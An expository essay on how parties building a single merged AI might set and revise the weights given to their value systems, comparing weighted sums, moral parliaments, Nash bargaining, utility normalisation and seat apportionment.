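# Setting and revising the weights of value systems inside a merged AI

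## Value systems sharing one AI, and the weights they hold

A merged AI is a single AI system that several parties build or adopt to act on all of their values. The parties could be states, companies, populations, moral traditions or earlier AIs. Each party has a value system, the set of goals or moral views it wants the AI to serve. These value systems will sometimes require different actions, so the parties have to give each one a weight, a number that sets how much it counts. A reweighting is any change to the weights after the merger.

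Nobody has built a merged AI, so all the evidence about how one might work is indirect. It consists of theorems, models with invented numbers, published scenarios, a few small experiments in aligning AI systems with more than one group, and the history of human institutions that have changed their members' voting weights. Even a correct theorem doesn't apply if real parties break its assumptions. Human institutions are an imperfect comparison because their members usually keep their own armies or bank accounts, which the parties to a merger may have handed over.

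Suppose three parties, A, B and C, build one AI. A pays for most of the computing hardware and could probably build an AI alone. B has by far the largest population. C is small and poor, but holds a moral view that many thoughtful people in A and B suspect is correct. If money or bargaining strength sets the weights, A gets the most weight. Weighting by population favours B, and C does best if the weights follow the probability that each moral view is right.

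### Why parties might merge

In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared cooperation between two AIs with cooperation between two corporations. Corporations can trade, but then they pay for haggling and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side hides information. Or they can merge, which removes some of those costs but adds the cost of making managers and staff serve the owners. Dai thought that AIs could avoid this added cost. They would create a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions (numerical scores for how much an agent wants each outcome), then transfer all their information and assets to it. Each original AI would need to check the new one only once, during its construction. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily until a single one remained.

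The argument depends heavily on that one check, and fails if somebody can alter the new AI afterwards. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai noted that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it could apparently not merge with an AI that lacks this property or answers to different humans. So the parties have to agree at the start on any power to change the merged AI, including its weights.

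The blogger Scott Alexander gave this kind of deal its usual name, the "value handshake". AIs that make one combine their goals instead of fighting over whose will prevail. The Slate Star Codex short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017) uses the phrase "values handshake" for a deal in which superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any human) adopt the average of their previous value systems. According to the story, both sides gain because most value systems are not directly opposed.

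Slate Star Codex's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), an April Fools' Day essay, gives a fuller version. One AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and another, from a different galaxy, wants thumbtacks. If they fight, either may lose everything, and both waste resources on weapons. The winner may end up too weak to resist a third party, and the loser may destroy a great deal before it is defeated. If both can predict who would win, they would learn nothing new by fighting. They could instead rewrite themselves as one AI that pursues both goals, weighted by each side's odds of victory.

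An agent that values paperclips and one that values thumbtacks could divide the universe instead of merging, but the essay gives two reasons to merge. First, some resources are better suited to paperclips and others to thumbtacks, and a single AI can put each to its best use without negotiating a trade. Second, a merged AI deals with outsiders as a single party. These are speculations about idealised agents, but the first reason is the ordinary economics of specialisation and should hold for any parties whose values differ without being exact opposites.

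Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) estimates the gain from avoiding a contest between the United States and China. Each has a 50% chance of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to take nearly everything. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1 unit, whereas an even split would give each side 5,000. In the model, each side cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls, so going from 1 unit to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 10,000. The contest is therefore worth the same to each side as a guaranteed 100 units, and an even split gives each fifty times as much. Both sides prefer the even split until one side's chance of winning rises above roughly 92%.

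Nearly all of this gain comes from the assumption about diminishing returns. For a party that values every unit equally, the gamble is worth 5,000.5 units on average, slightly more than the deal. One reader of Alexander's story made the same objection, that an AI whose utility rises in proportion to the number of paperclips would take a 50.001% chance of the whole universe over a certain half. Such an AI could still gain from a merger if war wastes resources or if resources are specialised, though it would bargain much harder. The Forethought calculation includes neither factor.

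The expected gain from a deal shrinks as it becomes clearer who would win. A party that grows confident of taking everything has a reason to break its promise, and no higher authority can stop a great power from doing so. Putting both sides' goals into one AI might prevent this. In AI Futures Project's scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a Chinese and an American AI form something like a corporate merger so that neither can defect.

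### A fixed weighted sum

The simplest design gives the merged AI one utility function and never changes it. Its formula comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who proved the underlying theorem in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). For the three parties it reads

$$U = w_A U_A + w_B U_B + w_C U_C + b$$

where $U_A$ is the utility of an outcome to A, $w_A$ is A's weight, and $b$ is a constant that makes no difference to any choice. The AI takes whichever action has the highest expected value of $U$.

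Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out three conditions from which the theorem follows:

- Each party ranks gambles by expected utility, that is, by averaging the utilities of the possible outcomes according to their probabilities.
- The overall ranking, which here is the merged AI's, works in the same way.
- If every party finds one gamble at least as good as another, the AI does too, and if some party also finds it strictly better, the AI ranks it strictly higher.

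Describing the options as "gambles" also assumes that everyone accepts the same probabilities, since these are part of each gamble's description. The parties then agree about what would probably happen under every policy and disagree only about what they want. Critch and Russell (2017) proved in *Servant of Many Masters* that when individuals, companies or states jointly obtain one AI and their beliefs differ, fixed weights can leave every party worse off than necessary.

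The weighted sum has a geometric explanation. With only two parties, A and B, each policy the AI could follow can be plotted as a point, with A's expected utility on one axis and B's on the other. The AI can choose between two policies at random, which fills in the line between their points, so the region of possible results is convex. The Pareto-optimal policies, those that nobody could improve for one party without making the other worse off, lie on the region's outer edge. At any point on that edge, a straight line can touch the region without crossing into it, and the line's slope gives a pair of weights for which that policy has the highest weighted sum of utilities. A's weight rises along the edge towards policies that A likes better.

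Efficiency therefore does very little to determine what the weights should be, because every point on the edge is efficient, including points where C gets almost nothing. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, makes the corresponding point about utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total or average well-being. Utilitarians count everyone equally, but the theorem implies equal weights only with an extra requirement of symmetry between people. With the third condition in its strong form, as above, each party's weight must be greater than zero, but it could be as small as a millionth.

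The weights have no meaning apart from the units of utility. In *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Mononen repeats a long-standing criticism that nobody can separate a person's weight from the scale of that person's utility in Harsanyi's framework. If A starts to score outcomes from 0 to 1,000 instead of 0 to 100 and its weight stays the same, it counts ten times as much as before. Greaves states Harsanyi's theorem without any weights by choosing suitable scales. A treaty that gives A, B and C one third each therefore doesn't settle how much each one counts unless it also specifies how to measure their utilities.

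Separate machines can also maximise a shared weighted sum. Dai suggested that minds which cannot merge could each modify themselves to maximise the same combined function, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify the change. Oesterheld similarly concludes that distant civilisations cooperating with each other get the full gains from trade when every participant maximises the same impartially weighted sum.

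### A parliament that keeps negotiating

The other design, a moral parliament, leaves more open. Delegates for different moral views negotiate and vote on decisions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sketched the idea in a blog post, *Moral uncertainty* (2009), as advice for one person who does not know which moral theory is correct. Such a person cannot just calculate an expected value, because many moral theories reject that method, and those that accept it may not share a unit. Bostrom gives the example of an action that raises total happiness by 5 units and lowers average happiness by 2. It is good on one theory and bad on another, and there is no obvious way to convert between their units.

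Bostrom's procedure starts from the person's credence in each theory, the probability they assign to its being correct. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to that credence. The delegates bargain for support on different issues and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. A minor theory's delegates can give way on issues that matter little to it and win support on the few that are vital. In Bostrom's example, someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism would live selfishly, except for donating part of their income to research on risks to humanity's survival.

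Under ordinary majority voting, a theory with 51% of the delegates could ignore the rest. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that each action's chance of being chosen equals its share of the votes, which gives them a reason to bargain with even a 10% faction. The parliament actually always takes the action with the most votes. He described the model as a metaphor, somewhat under-determined and probably not exactly right. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops a more specific version that uses proportional chances voting, in which an option's actual chance of selection equals its share of the votes.

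Bostrom can stipulate what the delegates believe when they are imaginary and inside one person's head, but in a merged AI, A, B and C are real and would read the design before signing it. If A and B together hold 51% of the seats and know that the largest vote always wins, they have little reason to bargain with C. A real lottery would restore C's leverage, but the merged AI would then sometimes take an action that most delegates oppose.

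Unlike the sum, the parliament can include views that nobody has managed to express as a utility function, such as a flat prohibition on lying. This is a clear advantage, but the parliament is also less predictable. Parties can check a formula before they commit to it, whereas they would have to guess where years of negotiation between delegates will lead.

### What A, B and C have to decide

Under either design, the three parties face the same decisions. They must choose the first weights, as coefficients in a sum or as seats in a parliament. They must choose a rule for revising the weights, which might keep them fixed, tie them by formula to population or some other quantity, or have the parties renegotiate them every twenty years. And they must decide who can invoke that rule, whether any one party, a majority, all three, or the AI itself.

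The choice of initial weights and the rule for revising them depend on each other. If a reweighting needs everyone's consent, whoever starts with a large weight can keep it indefinitely, so the parties should fight hardest over the initial weights. If any party can force a renegotiation at any time, the initial weights hardly matter, and influence goes to whoever is strongest at the time.

### The joint US-China proposal

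The closest thing to a concrete proposal is a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. On 15 March 2026, a user named OscarD replied to finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), a summary of the Forethought paper. OscarD suggested that the United States and China build one "consensus" superintelligence together and give each country some influence in its moral parliament. Forethought had seen merit in keeping two separate systems, which could compete healthily and trade with each other. OscarD worried more about war, threats and a wasteful rush for resources in space, and expected moral compromises to be easier inside one agent than between two. Another commenter, Will Aldred, described the proposal as essentially a value handshake.

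OscarD preferred a variant with less emphasis on shares. The two governments would agree on some core moral principles, or only on a process of moral reflection, and would train the AI on plenty of Western and Chinese texts. The AI would then act as it saw fit. Each side presumably believes that its own outlook is correct and would expect a fair process to vindicate it, which makes the deal easier to sign. But at least one side is likely to be disappointed, and the comment gives no revision rule for that case and no initial shares. OscarD granted that the idea is far outside current politics, but thought it solved the problem of enforcement. That seems right only once the joint AI is running, because until then either country could still train its own in secret.

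In the same discussion, Owen Cotton-Barratt asked whether the parties to an early deal could agree only on principles of exchange and trust wiser people in the future to interpret them fairly. He was commenting on early deals in general, but the idea also bears on revising weights. It would give A, B and C less to argue about when setting the first weights, though they would have to place enormous trust in the interpreters.

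MichaelDickens raised the main objection to the joint superintelligence a day after it was proposed. He replied that if the two countries are willing to cooperate at this level, they should agree not to build superintelligence until there is a broad consensus that people know how to build it safely. A global agreement on what it should do could follow. He was objecting to the order of these steps, not to shared control itself. The objection is strong because negotiated weights are worthless in an AI that does not reliably follow them.

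In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), Alexander presents a plan from the AI Futures Project that also puts delay first. The United States and China would jointly regulate AI development and hold off on superintelligence while researchers and AIs work on alignment. The choice of values would come later, after a long debate. Alexander expects that each country would then probably give its AIs its own values or let companies and individuals choose, and that the AIs would bargain with each other to settle any conflicts.

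## How a weight turns into influence over decisions

Suppose A and B leave C aside and agree that A's values have a weight of 60 and B's a weight of 40. Whether those weights come from credence, population or bargaining strength doesn't matter here. Their merged AI has one unit of resources to divide, with a share $x$ going to A and $1-x$ to B. The weights alone don't determine $x$, because different decision rules produce very different divisions from the same weights.

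Take linear utilities first, so that twice the resources are worth twice as much to each party. In a majority vote, A's 60 seats beat B's 40 and A takes everything. The weighted sum has the same result. It comes to

$$0.6x + 0.4(1-x) = 0.4 + 0.2x$$

which is highest at $x = 1$. Each bit of resources that moves from B to A adds 0.6 and subtracts 0.4, however little B has left. Proportional chances voting gives A a 60% chance of everything and B a 40% chance. Asymmetric Nash bargaining, which maximises the product of the parties' gains with each gain raised to the power of its party's weight, gives A 60% of the resources and B 40%.

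Now suppose that each party's utility is the square root of its share, so that the first resources are worth more than the last. The weighted sum, $0.6\sqrt{x} + 0.4\sqrt{1-x}$, peaks when A's share, $x$, is $9/13$, or about 69%.

| Decision rule | Linear utilities | Square-root utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A gets everything | A gets everything |
| Weighted sum | A gets everything | A gets about 69% |
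| Proportional chances voting | 60% chance that A gets everything, 40% that B does | An agreed split, with A's share between 36% and 84% |
| Asymmetric Nash bargaining | A gets 60% | A gets 60% |

The weighted sum and the Nash rule belong to one family. Its members maximise

$$\left(w_A u_A^{\rho} + w_B u_B^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the parties' gains and $\rho$ is a number no greater than 1. At $\rho = 1$ this is the weighted sum, and as $\rho$ approaches 0 it becomes the Nash rule. Lower values favour whoever is worse off. With linear utilities, A's share is 55% at $\rho = -1$ and 51% at $\rho = -9$, so the weights gradually stop mattering. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), which is about gathering limited feedback from different groups, includes a proof of a similar result. For any given positive weights, a low enough $\rho$ makes the weighted and unweighted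 versions pick the same allocation, the one that is best for the worst-off group. Parties could spend years negotiating weights for a rule that barely uses them.

Guarantees have a similar effect. If the treaty promises B at least 25%, the weighted sum with linear utilities gives A 75%, as it would if A's weight were 51 or 90. In the more general analysis in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), a floor under a party's welfare raises its effective weight above its official one. A limit on how much the others may lose by accommodating a party lowers that party's influence relative to theirs.

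Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, compared two rules by training simple software agents on grid versions of the trolley problem. In one version, a runaway trolley is heading for a large group, and the agent can do nothing, divert the trolley towards two people, or stop it by pushing one man onto the track. Pushing scores best under utilitarianism. Doing nothing scores best under the deontological theory, which counts only harm the agent causes, and diverting the trolley is the compromise.

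Under "Nash voting", a different procedure from Nash bargaining, each theory has an equal budget of votes, which the agent multiplies by its credence in the theory. The theory with the most credence determined the choice even when its lead was slight, and the agent almost never chose the compromise. Under "variance voting", which rescales each theory's scores to the same spread before adding them up, the agent chose the compromise when the credences were fairly close. The difference arises because, in a single decision, a theory with a budget does best by putting all its votes on the option it ranks highest. The environments are toys, but this reason should also apply outside them.

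Parties can also adopt a voting rule without noticing. Developers commonly train language models by fitting a score to people's choices between pairs of answers. According to the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), this behaves like the Borda rule, an election method in which an option earns a point for every rival ranked below it. The scores can shift when the set includes several near-copies of one answer. If A and B pooled their feedback and trained a model this way, they would in effect have chosen a voting system whose results can depend on near-copies.

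### Asymmetric Nash bargaining

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use credences as the exponents. With weights of 60 and 40, the AI picks the option that maximises

$$(u_A - d_A)^{0.6}\,(u_B - d_B)^{0.4}$$

where $u_A$ is A's utility from the option and $d_A$ is A's utility at the disagreement point, the outcome if there is no deal. Maximising this product is the same as maximising a weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains. A logarithm falls without limit as a gain approaches zero, so no benefit to A can justify leaving B with no gain at all.

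The example above set both disagreement utilities to zero. Suppose instead that A would get half the resources without a deal and B would get nothing. With linear utilities, each party first receives its disagreement payoff, and they split the rest 60:40. A ends up with 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 80%. A treaty that specifies the weights but not the disagreement point therefore leaves much of the division undecided.

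Greaves and Cotton-Barratt were writing about moral theories in one person's head, where nothing real happens if the theories "fail to agree". They list several points one could use as the fallback, including each theory's worst available outcome and a credence-weighted lottery over the theories' favourite options. States or companies have a real fallback before they merge, but once they have handed over their assets, it may be whatever the treaty stipulates.

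The rule also gives different answers depending on how many issues the AI settles at once. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of extinction. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory, on which the donation matters far more, and a common-sense theory, on which the choice about killing matters far more. If she applies the rule to each choice separately, she flips a coin for each, and the outcome scores an average of 0 on both theories, on a scale from −10 to 10. If she treats them as one decision, she lets two people die and funds work on extinction risk, which scores 9 on both theories.

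A weighted sum reaches that compromise however the issues are bundled, which is one reason Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer it, with suitably rescaled utilities, to Nash bargaining. Their other main objection is that with linear utilities the Nash rule treats a 60:40 split of a budget and a 60:40 lottery over the whole budget as equally good, though people who want to split a budget would rarely be happy to gamble it. This seems less serious in a merged AI, since parties with truly linear utilities are themselves indifferent between the two. The Nash rule's dependence on how issues are bundled is a bigger problem, because whoever sets the agenda could exploit it.

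### Proportional chances voting

In Newberry and Ord's version, each delegate has one vote on each motion. Before voting, delegates can trade votes across motions, propose new options or agree to back a compromise. Each option then wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. This bargaining distinguishes the method from drawing a delegate at random and doing what that delegate wants.

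With linear utilities, A and B have nothing to bargain over. A won't accept less than a guaranteed 60% and B won't accept less than 40%, so no split is better for both than the lottery. With square-root utilities, A values its 60% chance of everything the same as a guaranteed 36%, and B values its 40% chance the same as a guaranteed 16%. Both gain from any split that gives A between 36% and 84%. If they agree on one, every delegate votes for it and it wins with certainty, so the lottery affects the outcome only as the threat if they don't agree.

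Like Bostrom, Newberry and Ord have the delegates negotiate and vote as if a lottery will decide, but then choose the option with the most votes (plurality voting). Real parties would know this, so A would have no reason to accept 84%. Even if the delegates don't know, the method helps B only when a deal is possible. With linear utilities, the delegates vote 60 to 40 for their own parties, and A gets the whole unit under plurality voting. B's 40 seats would matter in such cases only if a lottery actually decided the outcome.

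### Voting power

The Banzhaf index measures how often a party's votes decide the outcome. It counts the critical members of every winning coalition, those without whom the coalition would lose. A party's power is its share of all these critical positions.

With C back, A, B and C have 50, 49 and 1 seats, and a motion needs 51 votes to pass. Brodie (2011), in *Power in Weighted Voting Systems*, presents these numbers as a famous example. The winning coalitions are A with B, A with C, and all three together. Both members are critical in each pair. In the coalition of three, only A is critical, because A can win with either partner but B and C have just 50 votes between them. A is therefore critical three times and the others once each, which gives A 60% of the power and B and C 20% each, even though B has 49 times as many seats as C.

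If one seat moves from A to B, their shares of power swap, so B has 60% and A has 20%. The parties therefore have good reason to fight over single seats.

A party can also have seats but no power, depending on how many votes are needed to win. The lawyer John Banzhaf made this complaint in 1965 about the board of Nassau County, New York, whose six members had 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes. He assumed that 16 votes were enough to win, in which case any two of the three largest members could pass a motion and the three smallest could never change a result. But the board apparently required 19 votes. The two largest members had only 18 between them, so even a member with one vote could be decisive.

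The index treats all combinations of votes as equally likely, which is reasonable only if nobody knows which parties will vote together. If C always votes with B, then A's 50 seats face a bloc of 50. Neither side can pass anything alone, and A's power drops from 60% to 50%.

The order of votes can matter too, as Newberry and Ord's example of a voting cycle illustrates. Suppose A, B and C each have a third of the seats. A ranks three options in the order X, Y, Z, while B ranks them Y, Z, X and C ranks them Z, X, Y. Two thirds of the delegates prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. If the parliament votes on one pair and then puts the winner against the remaining option, the remaining option always wins. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the outcome, even with no more seats than anyone else.

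### Putting utilities on a common scale

A weighted sum, unlike an allocation of seats, needs a common unit of utility, and a party can gain influence by inflating the utilities it reports. In the example with square-root utilities, B's share is about 31%. If B doubles all its reported utilities and the AI uses them without adjustment, B's share rises to 64%. This doesn't work under asymmetric Nash bargaining, because doubling B's gains multiplies the product by the same factor for every option. *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (2026) includes a proof of this for the unweighted Nash product and a two-agent example in which a mechanism that uses raw reports can be exploited.

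The obvious remedy for a weighted sum is normalisation, which means rescaling each party's utilities by a common standard before adding them. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) compares several standards. Range normalisation sets each party's best option to 1 and its worst to 0. Variance normalisation gives each party's utilities the same variance, a measure of how widely they spread around their average.

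The choice between range and variance normalisation matters most when the parties' scores are distributed differently. Suppose the AI has ten possible policies. Five break a strict rule of C's, so C scores those five at 0 and the other five at 1. B scores one policy at 0, one at 1 and the other eight at 0.5. Both sets of scores have the same range, but the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 0.5 for C and about 0.22 for B. Switching from range to variance normalisation therefore multiplies B's influence relative to C's by about 2.2.

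Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject range normalisation because it gives too much influence to views like C's. They imagine Sophie, who has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism and 1% in an absolute ban on lying. The utilitarian scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. Range normalisation makes the lie as bad on the absolutist theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the utilitarian one. It therefore implies that Sophie should tell the truth, even if her credence in the ban were 0.000001%.

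"Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons" tentatively concludes that equalising the variance of each party's utilities is the best statistical method for giving parties equal say. Its main argument starts from a party that is indifferent between all options and so has no effect on the decision. The paper measures a party's "say" by how far its utilities are from complete indifference, and gives every party the same distance. If distance means ordinary straight-line distance, this equalises variance. Other definitions of distance lead to other methods, including range normalisation, and the paper acknowledges that straight-line distance is not obviously the right one. A second argument, based on voting power adjusted for how much is at stake, also favours variance.

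One objection is that some moral theories really do have higher stakes than others, and that nobody can be unfair to a theory. This objection is weaker in a merged AI, because the parties behind the value systems are often people or groups, who can be treated unfairly.

One weakness of variance normalisation is that options nobody wants can change the result. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to their basic trolley problem, where the agent can only divert the trolley towards one person or let it hit a group. Doomsday scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology, so neither theory ever favours it, but adding it changed many decisions from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. With five people in the group, equal credences, and normalisation over only the options available, the two theories tie without doomsday. Adding doomsday spreads out utilitarianism's scores so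 much that rescaling shrinks its preference for saving the five, and deontology's preference for doing nothing then counts nearly eight times as much.

A party in a merged AI could exploit this by proposing policies that its rivals find horrifying. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the variance only across Pareto-optimal options, which would exclude doomsday. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord would measure it across all the decisions an agent might face, weighted by the agent's prior probability of facing each one. This makes the variance harder to manipulate with one proposal and lets a party treat some decisions as more important than others. But A, B and C would then have to agree on a forecast of every decision the AI might face.

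No normalisation stops a party from lying about the shape of its preferences. The post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that every method with Pareto-optimal results, including Nash bargaining, is open to lying unless it makes one party a dictator. If A and B both have square-root utilities and report them honestly, the Nash rule gives A 60%. If A pretends that its utility is linear, A gets 75%. According to the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), such strategic reporting is the main issue when several parties' preferences shape one model, and some researchers are designing mechanisms that reward honesty. Inspecting the AI might also help, since Ecoffet and Lehman point out that computing the preferences of a theory represented inside an AI is in principle easier than getting honest answers from people.

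### Rounding shares into seats

Credences and headcounts rarely convert to whole numbers of delegates. Newberry and Ord's simplest parliament has 100 delegates, one for each percentage point of credence, and they note that it isn't clear what a fraction of a delegate would be. They suggest a larger parliament, which works for any set of fractions but could require an enormous number of seats.

Rounding distorts very small shares most. In a parliament of 100 seats, a party with a 0.4% share gets no seats under ordinary rounding. If every party is guaranteed a seat, as every US state is in the House of Representatives, the party gets 1% of the seats, two and a half times its share. It could then split into two parties of 0.2% each and claim two seats.

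Under some methods of allocating seats, a party can paradoxically lose a seat when the parliament grows. The United States used one such method for much of the nineteenth century. It rounded down each state's exact share of seats, then gave the leftover seats to the states with the largest fractions. Suppose three parties have populations of 6, 6 and 2 million. With ten seats, the exact shares are about 4.29, 4.29 and 1.43, so the smallest party gets the leftover seat and the result is 4, 4 and 2. With eleven seats, the shares are about 4.71, 4.71 and 1.57, so the two larger parties get the leftover seats and the result is 5, 5 and 1. Officials found the same effect after the 1880 census, when Alabama would have had eight seats in a House of 299 but seven in a House of 300.

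The population paradox is more troublesome for an AI whose weights follow changing figures. A state can grow faster than another and still lose a seat to it, as Virginia did to Maine after the 1900 census. Michel Balinski and Peyton Young proved that with four or more states, no method can always avoid this paradox and also satisfy the quota rule, which requires each state's seats to equal its exact share rounded either up or down (MathWorld, *Balinski-Young Impossibility Theorem*).

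According to the American Mathematical Society, the methods that work well when populations change are divisor methods, which divide every population by a common number and round the results in a fixed way, adjusting the divisor until the seats add up. They can occasionally leave a party more than a full seat away from its exact share. For a merged AI, this is probably a lesser fault than taking a seat from a growing party, which would have an obvious grievance. A, B and C could avoid both faults with a suitable divisor method, because the theorem applies only to four or more parties, but that might no longer be possible if they admitted a fourth.

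Software delegates could also carry fractional votes, which would remove the need to round. Rounding can greatly change a value system's influence. Suppose value systems A, B and C have exact shares of 50.4%, 48.9% and 0.7%. With fractional votes and majority rule, A wins every vote on its own. Rounding down and giving the leftover seats to the largest fractions produces 50, 49 and 1 seats, so A needs a partner to pass anything.

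## Setting weights by credence in each moral view

Credence is the only basis for the weights that helps C, whose moral view many people in A and B suspect is correct. Each view gets seats in proportion to its credence, so a credence of 20% gives C's view 20 out of 100 seats, no matter how few people hold it.

The main rival in the literature on moral uncertainty is a weighted sum with credences as the weights, known as maximising expected choiceworthiness. Its best-known problem is fanaticism, where a view with a tiny credence can determine the decision if the stakes are enormous according to that view. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects are not sentient. About 10<sup>19</sup> insects are alive at any time, more than a billion for every human. If a sentient insect mattered as much as a person, a credence of one in a million in insect sentience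 would still make insects count over a thousand times as much as humanity. Heiyau therefore gives nearly all her time and money to helping insects, even though she is almost sure that this is worthless.

In a large enough moral parliament, a view with a credence of one in a million gets one delegate in a million. Newberry and Ord point out that a view doesn't gain delegates if it counts more situations as high-stakes, because only credence determines the number of delegates. This protection matters more in a merger than when one person weighs moral views alone, because a party that wants power can exaggerate the stakes.

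Using credences as exponents in Nash bargaining protects less well against fanaticism. Suppose one view has 99% credence and another has 1%. The larger view would lose 1 unit by giving way completely and a further 100 if there were no deal. The smaller view gets nothing if the larger view's favourite option is chosen or if there is no deal. A condition that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive implies that the Nash rule then chooses the smaller view's favourite outright. They are unsure whether fanaticism is a fault, but parties with 99% of the credence would probably think so.

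### Splitting a view into variants

Some rules count parties instead of delegates. "My Favourite Theory", for example, follows whichever theory has the highest credence. Newberry and Ord imagine someone with 10% credence in egoism and 90% credence split evenly among ten variants of utilitarianism. Each variant has only 9%, so the rule follows egoism, even if the person is 90% sure that the act it selects is wrong. If a merged AI always followed its largest party, one party could defeat a larger one by encouraging it to split.

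With seats, the ten variants have 90 delegates in total whether they sit as one party or ten, and the result is the same if they all vote alike. But if they back ten slightly different options and the option with the most votes wins, each of their options gets 9 votes and egoism wins with 10. To win, the variants would have to agree on a joint option before the vote. Agreement matters less under proportional chances voting, because their options would together have a 90% chance of being chosen even without it.

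Credences used as exponents also pass the test. If a view with 60% credence splits into two identical copies with 30% each, their gains enter the product as $g^{0.3} \times g^{0.3} = g^{0.6}$, the same as before. But the ordinary, symmetric Nash rule counts every bargainer equally, so a view can gain by splitting. Suppose A and B divide a gain of 12 units that both value linearly. Each gets 6. If A first splits into two identical parties that both value everything going to A's cause, A's side gets 8.

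### Credence as a share of resources

*The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* (Lloyd) and *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) propose giving each moral theory a share of resources based on one's credence in it. They model each theory as an owner that can use its share freely or trade with the other owners.

Both works start with a donor torn between two charities. In Lloyd's version, the donor has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours protecting future generations from climate change. On each theory, a dollar to its favoured charity is worth five times as much as a dollar to the other. The expected choiceworthiness of each dollar is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 if given to health and 2.6 if given to future generations, so a donor who maximises expected choiceworthiness should give everything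 to health. Many people instead feel that a 60:40 split is right, and the owners produce that split because neither has anything to gain from trade.

As with A and B earlier, 60 delegates out of 100 would give health the whole budget under majority voting, while exponents of 0.6 and 0.4 would give it 60% if both theories' utilities are linear in money. Lloyd shows that the 60% depends on this linearity. Suppose the health theory is averse to risk, with utility equal to the square root of its share, while the other theory's utility stays linear. If the fallback is a 60:40 lottery over the whole budget, health gets only about half. If the fallback is worth nothing to either theory, health gets 43%, less than the theory with the lower credence. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory should get less money because of its attitude to risk, and it is hard to think of one if the weights are meant to reflect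 how likely each theory is to be correct.

Ownership also lets theories trade so that each can put more resources into what it values most. In another of Lloyd's examples, two theories with equal credence each get 50 units now and 50 units later. The first theory most values a good available only now, and the second most values one available only later. If each theory directs only its own units, both score 750. If the second theory trades its 50 units now for the first theory's 50 units later, both score 1,100.

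The two works divide the gains from such trades differently. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the symmetric Nash rule, which omits the exponents that would weight the parties, and consider the omission unimportant for their purposes. The exponents would matter in a merger, because without them a party couldn't enlarge its initial endowment by splitting, but it could get more of the gains from trade.

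Lloyd wanted a method that also works for theories that don't rank gambles by expected utility. For each possible deal, Lloyd's method calculates the fraction of deals that each theory ranks no higher than that one. It then picks the deal whose lowest fraction is highest. If three theories rank three deals, from best to worst, as X, Y, Z; Z, Y, X; and Y, X, Z, it picks Y, the only deal that no theory ranks last. Extra copies of a theory don't change the lowest fraction, so a theory gains nothing by being split under this method.

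### The objection about stakes

Dividing resources between moral theories in proportion to credence can be disastrous when the parts of a decision interact. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a flooding mine with ten giraffes in one shaft and twenty canaries in another. Blocking one shaft with bricks saves all the animals in it and drowns the others. Blocking neither saves six giraffes and twelve canaries, and dividing the bricks between the shafts kills every animal. If someone has equal credence in a theory that counts a canary as much as a giraffe and one that counts it a quarter as much, dividing the bricks 50:50 matches their credences but is the worst option on both theories.

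Bargaining solves this case. Since the options are indivisible, each theory gets a chance of deciding equal to its credence, instead of a share of the bricks. A coin toss between the two shafts is worth 15 on average to the first theory and 7.5 to the second. Blocking neither is worth 16 and 8, so agreeing to block neither is better by both theories' standards.

Separate spending can also cancel out. In a second case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, half of a donor's money would pay for extra births and half for contraception, which achieves nothing by either theory's standards. Both theories rank spending all of it on bed nets against malaria above this split, and the Nash rule selects the bed nets.

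When there is no deal to make, the objection is harder to answer. Suppose someone has 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and 90% in one that forbids it. With the lottery tickets, there is a 10% chance that the person pushes him. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Their alternative is to take the most probable option, which leaves the minority theory with no influence over that choice.

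Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a person with 60% credence that eating meat is fine and 40% that it is as bad as cannibalism. The person only slightly prefers the taste of meat, so avoiding it seems sensible. A parliament that votes on this question alone would allow meat by 60 votes to 40. If it also had other questions to settle, the 40 delegates who oppose meat could trade their votes on those for a ban.

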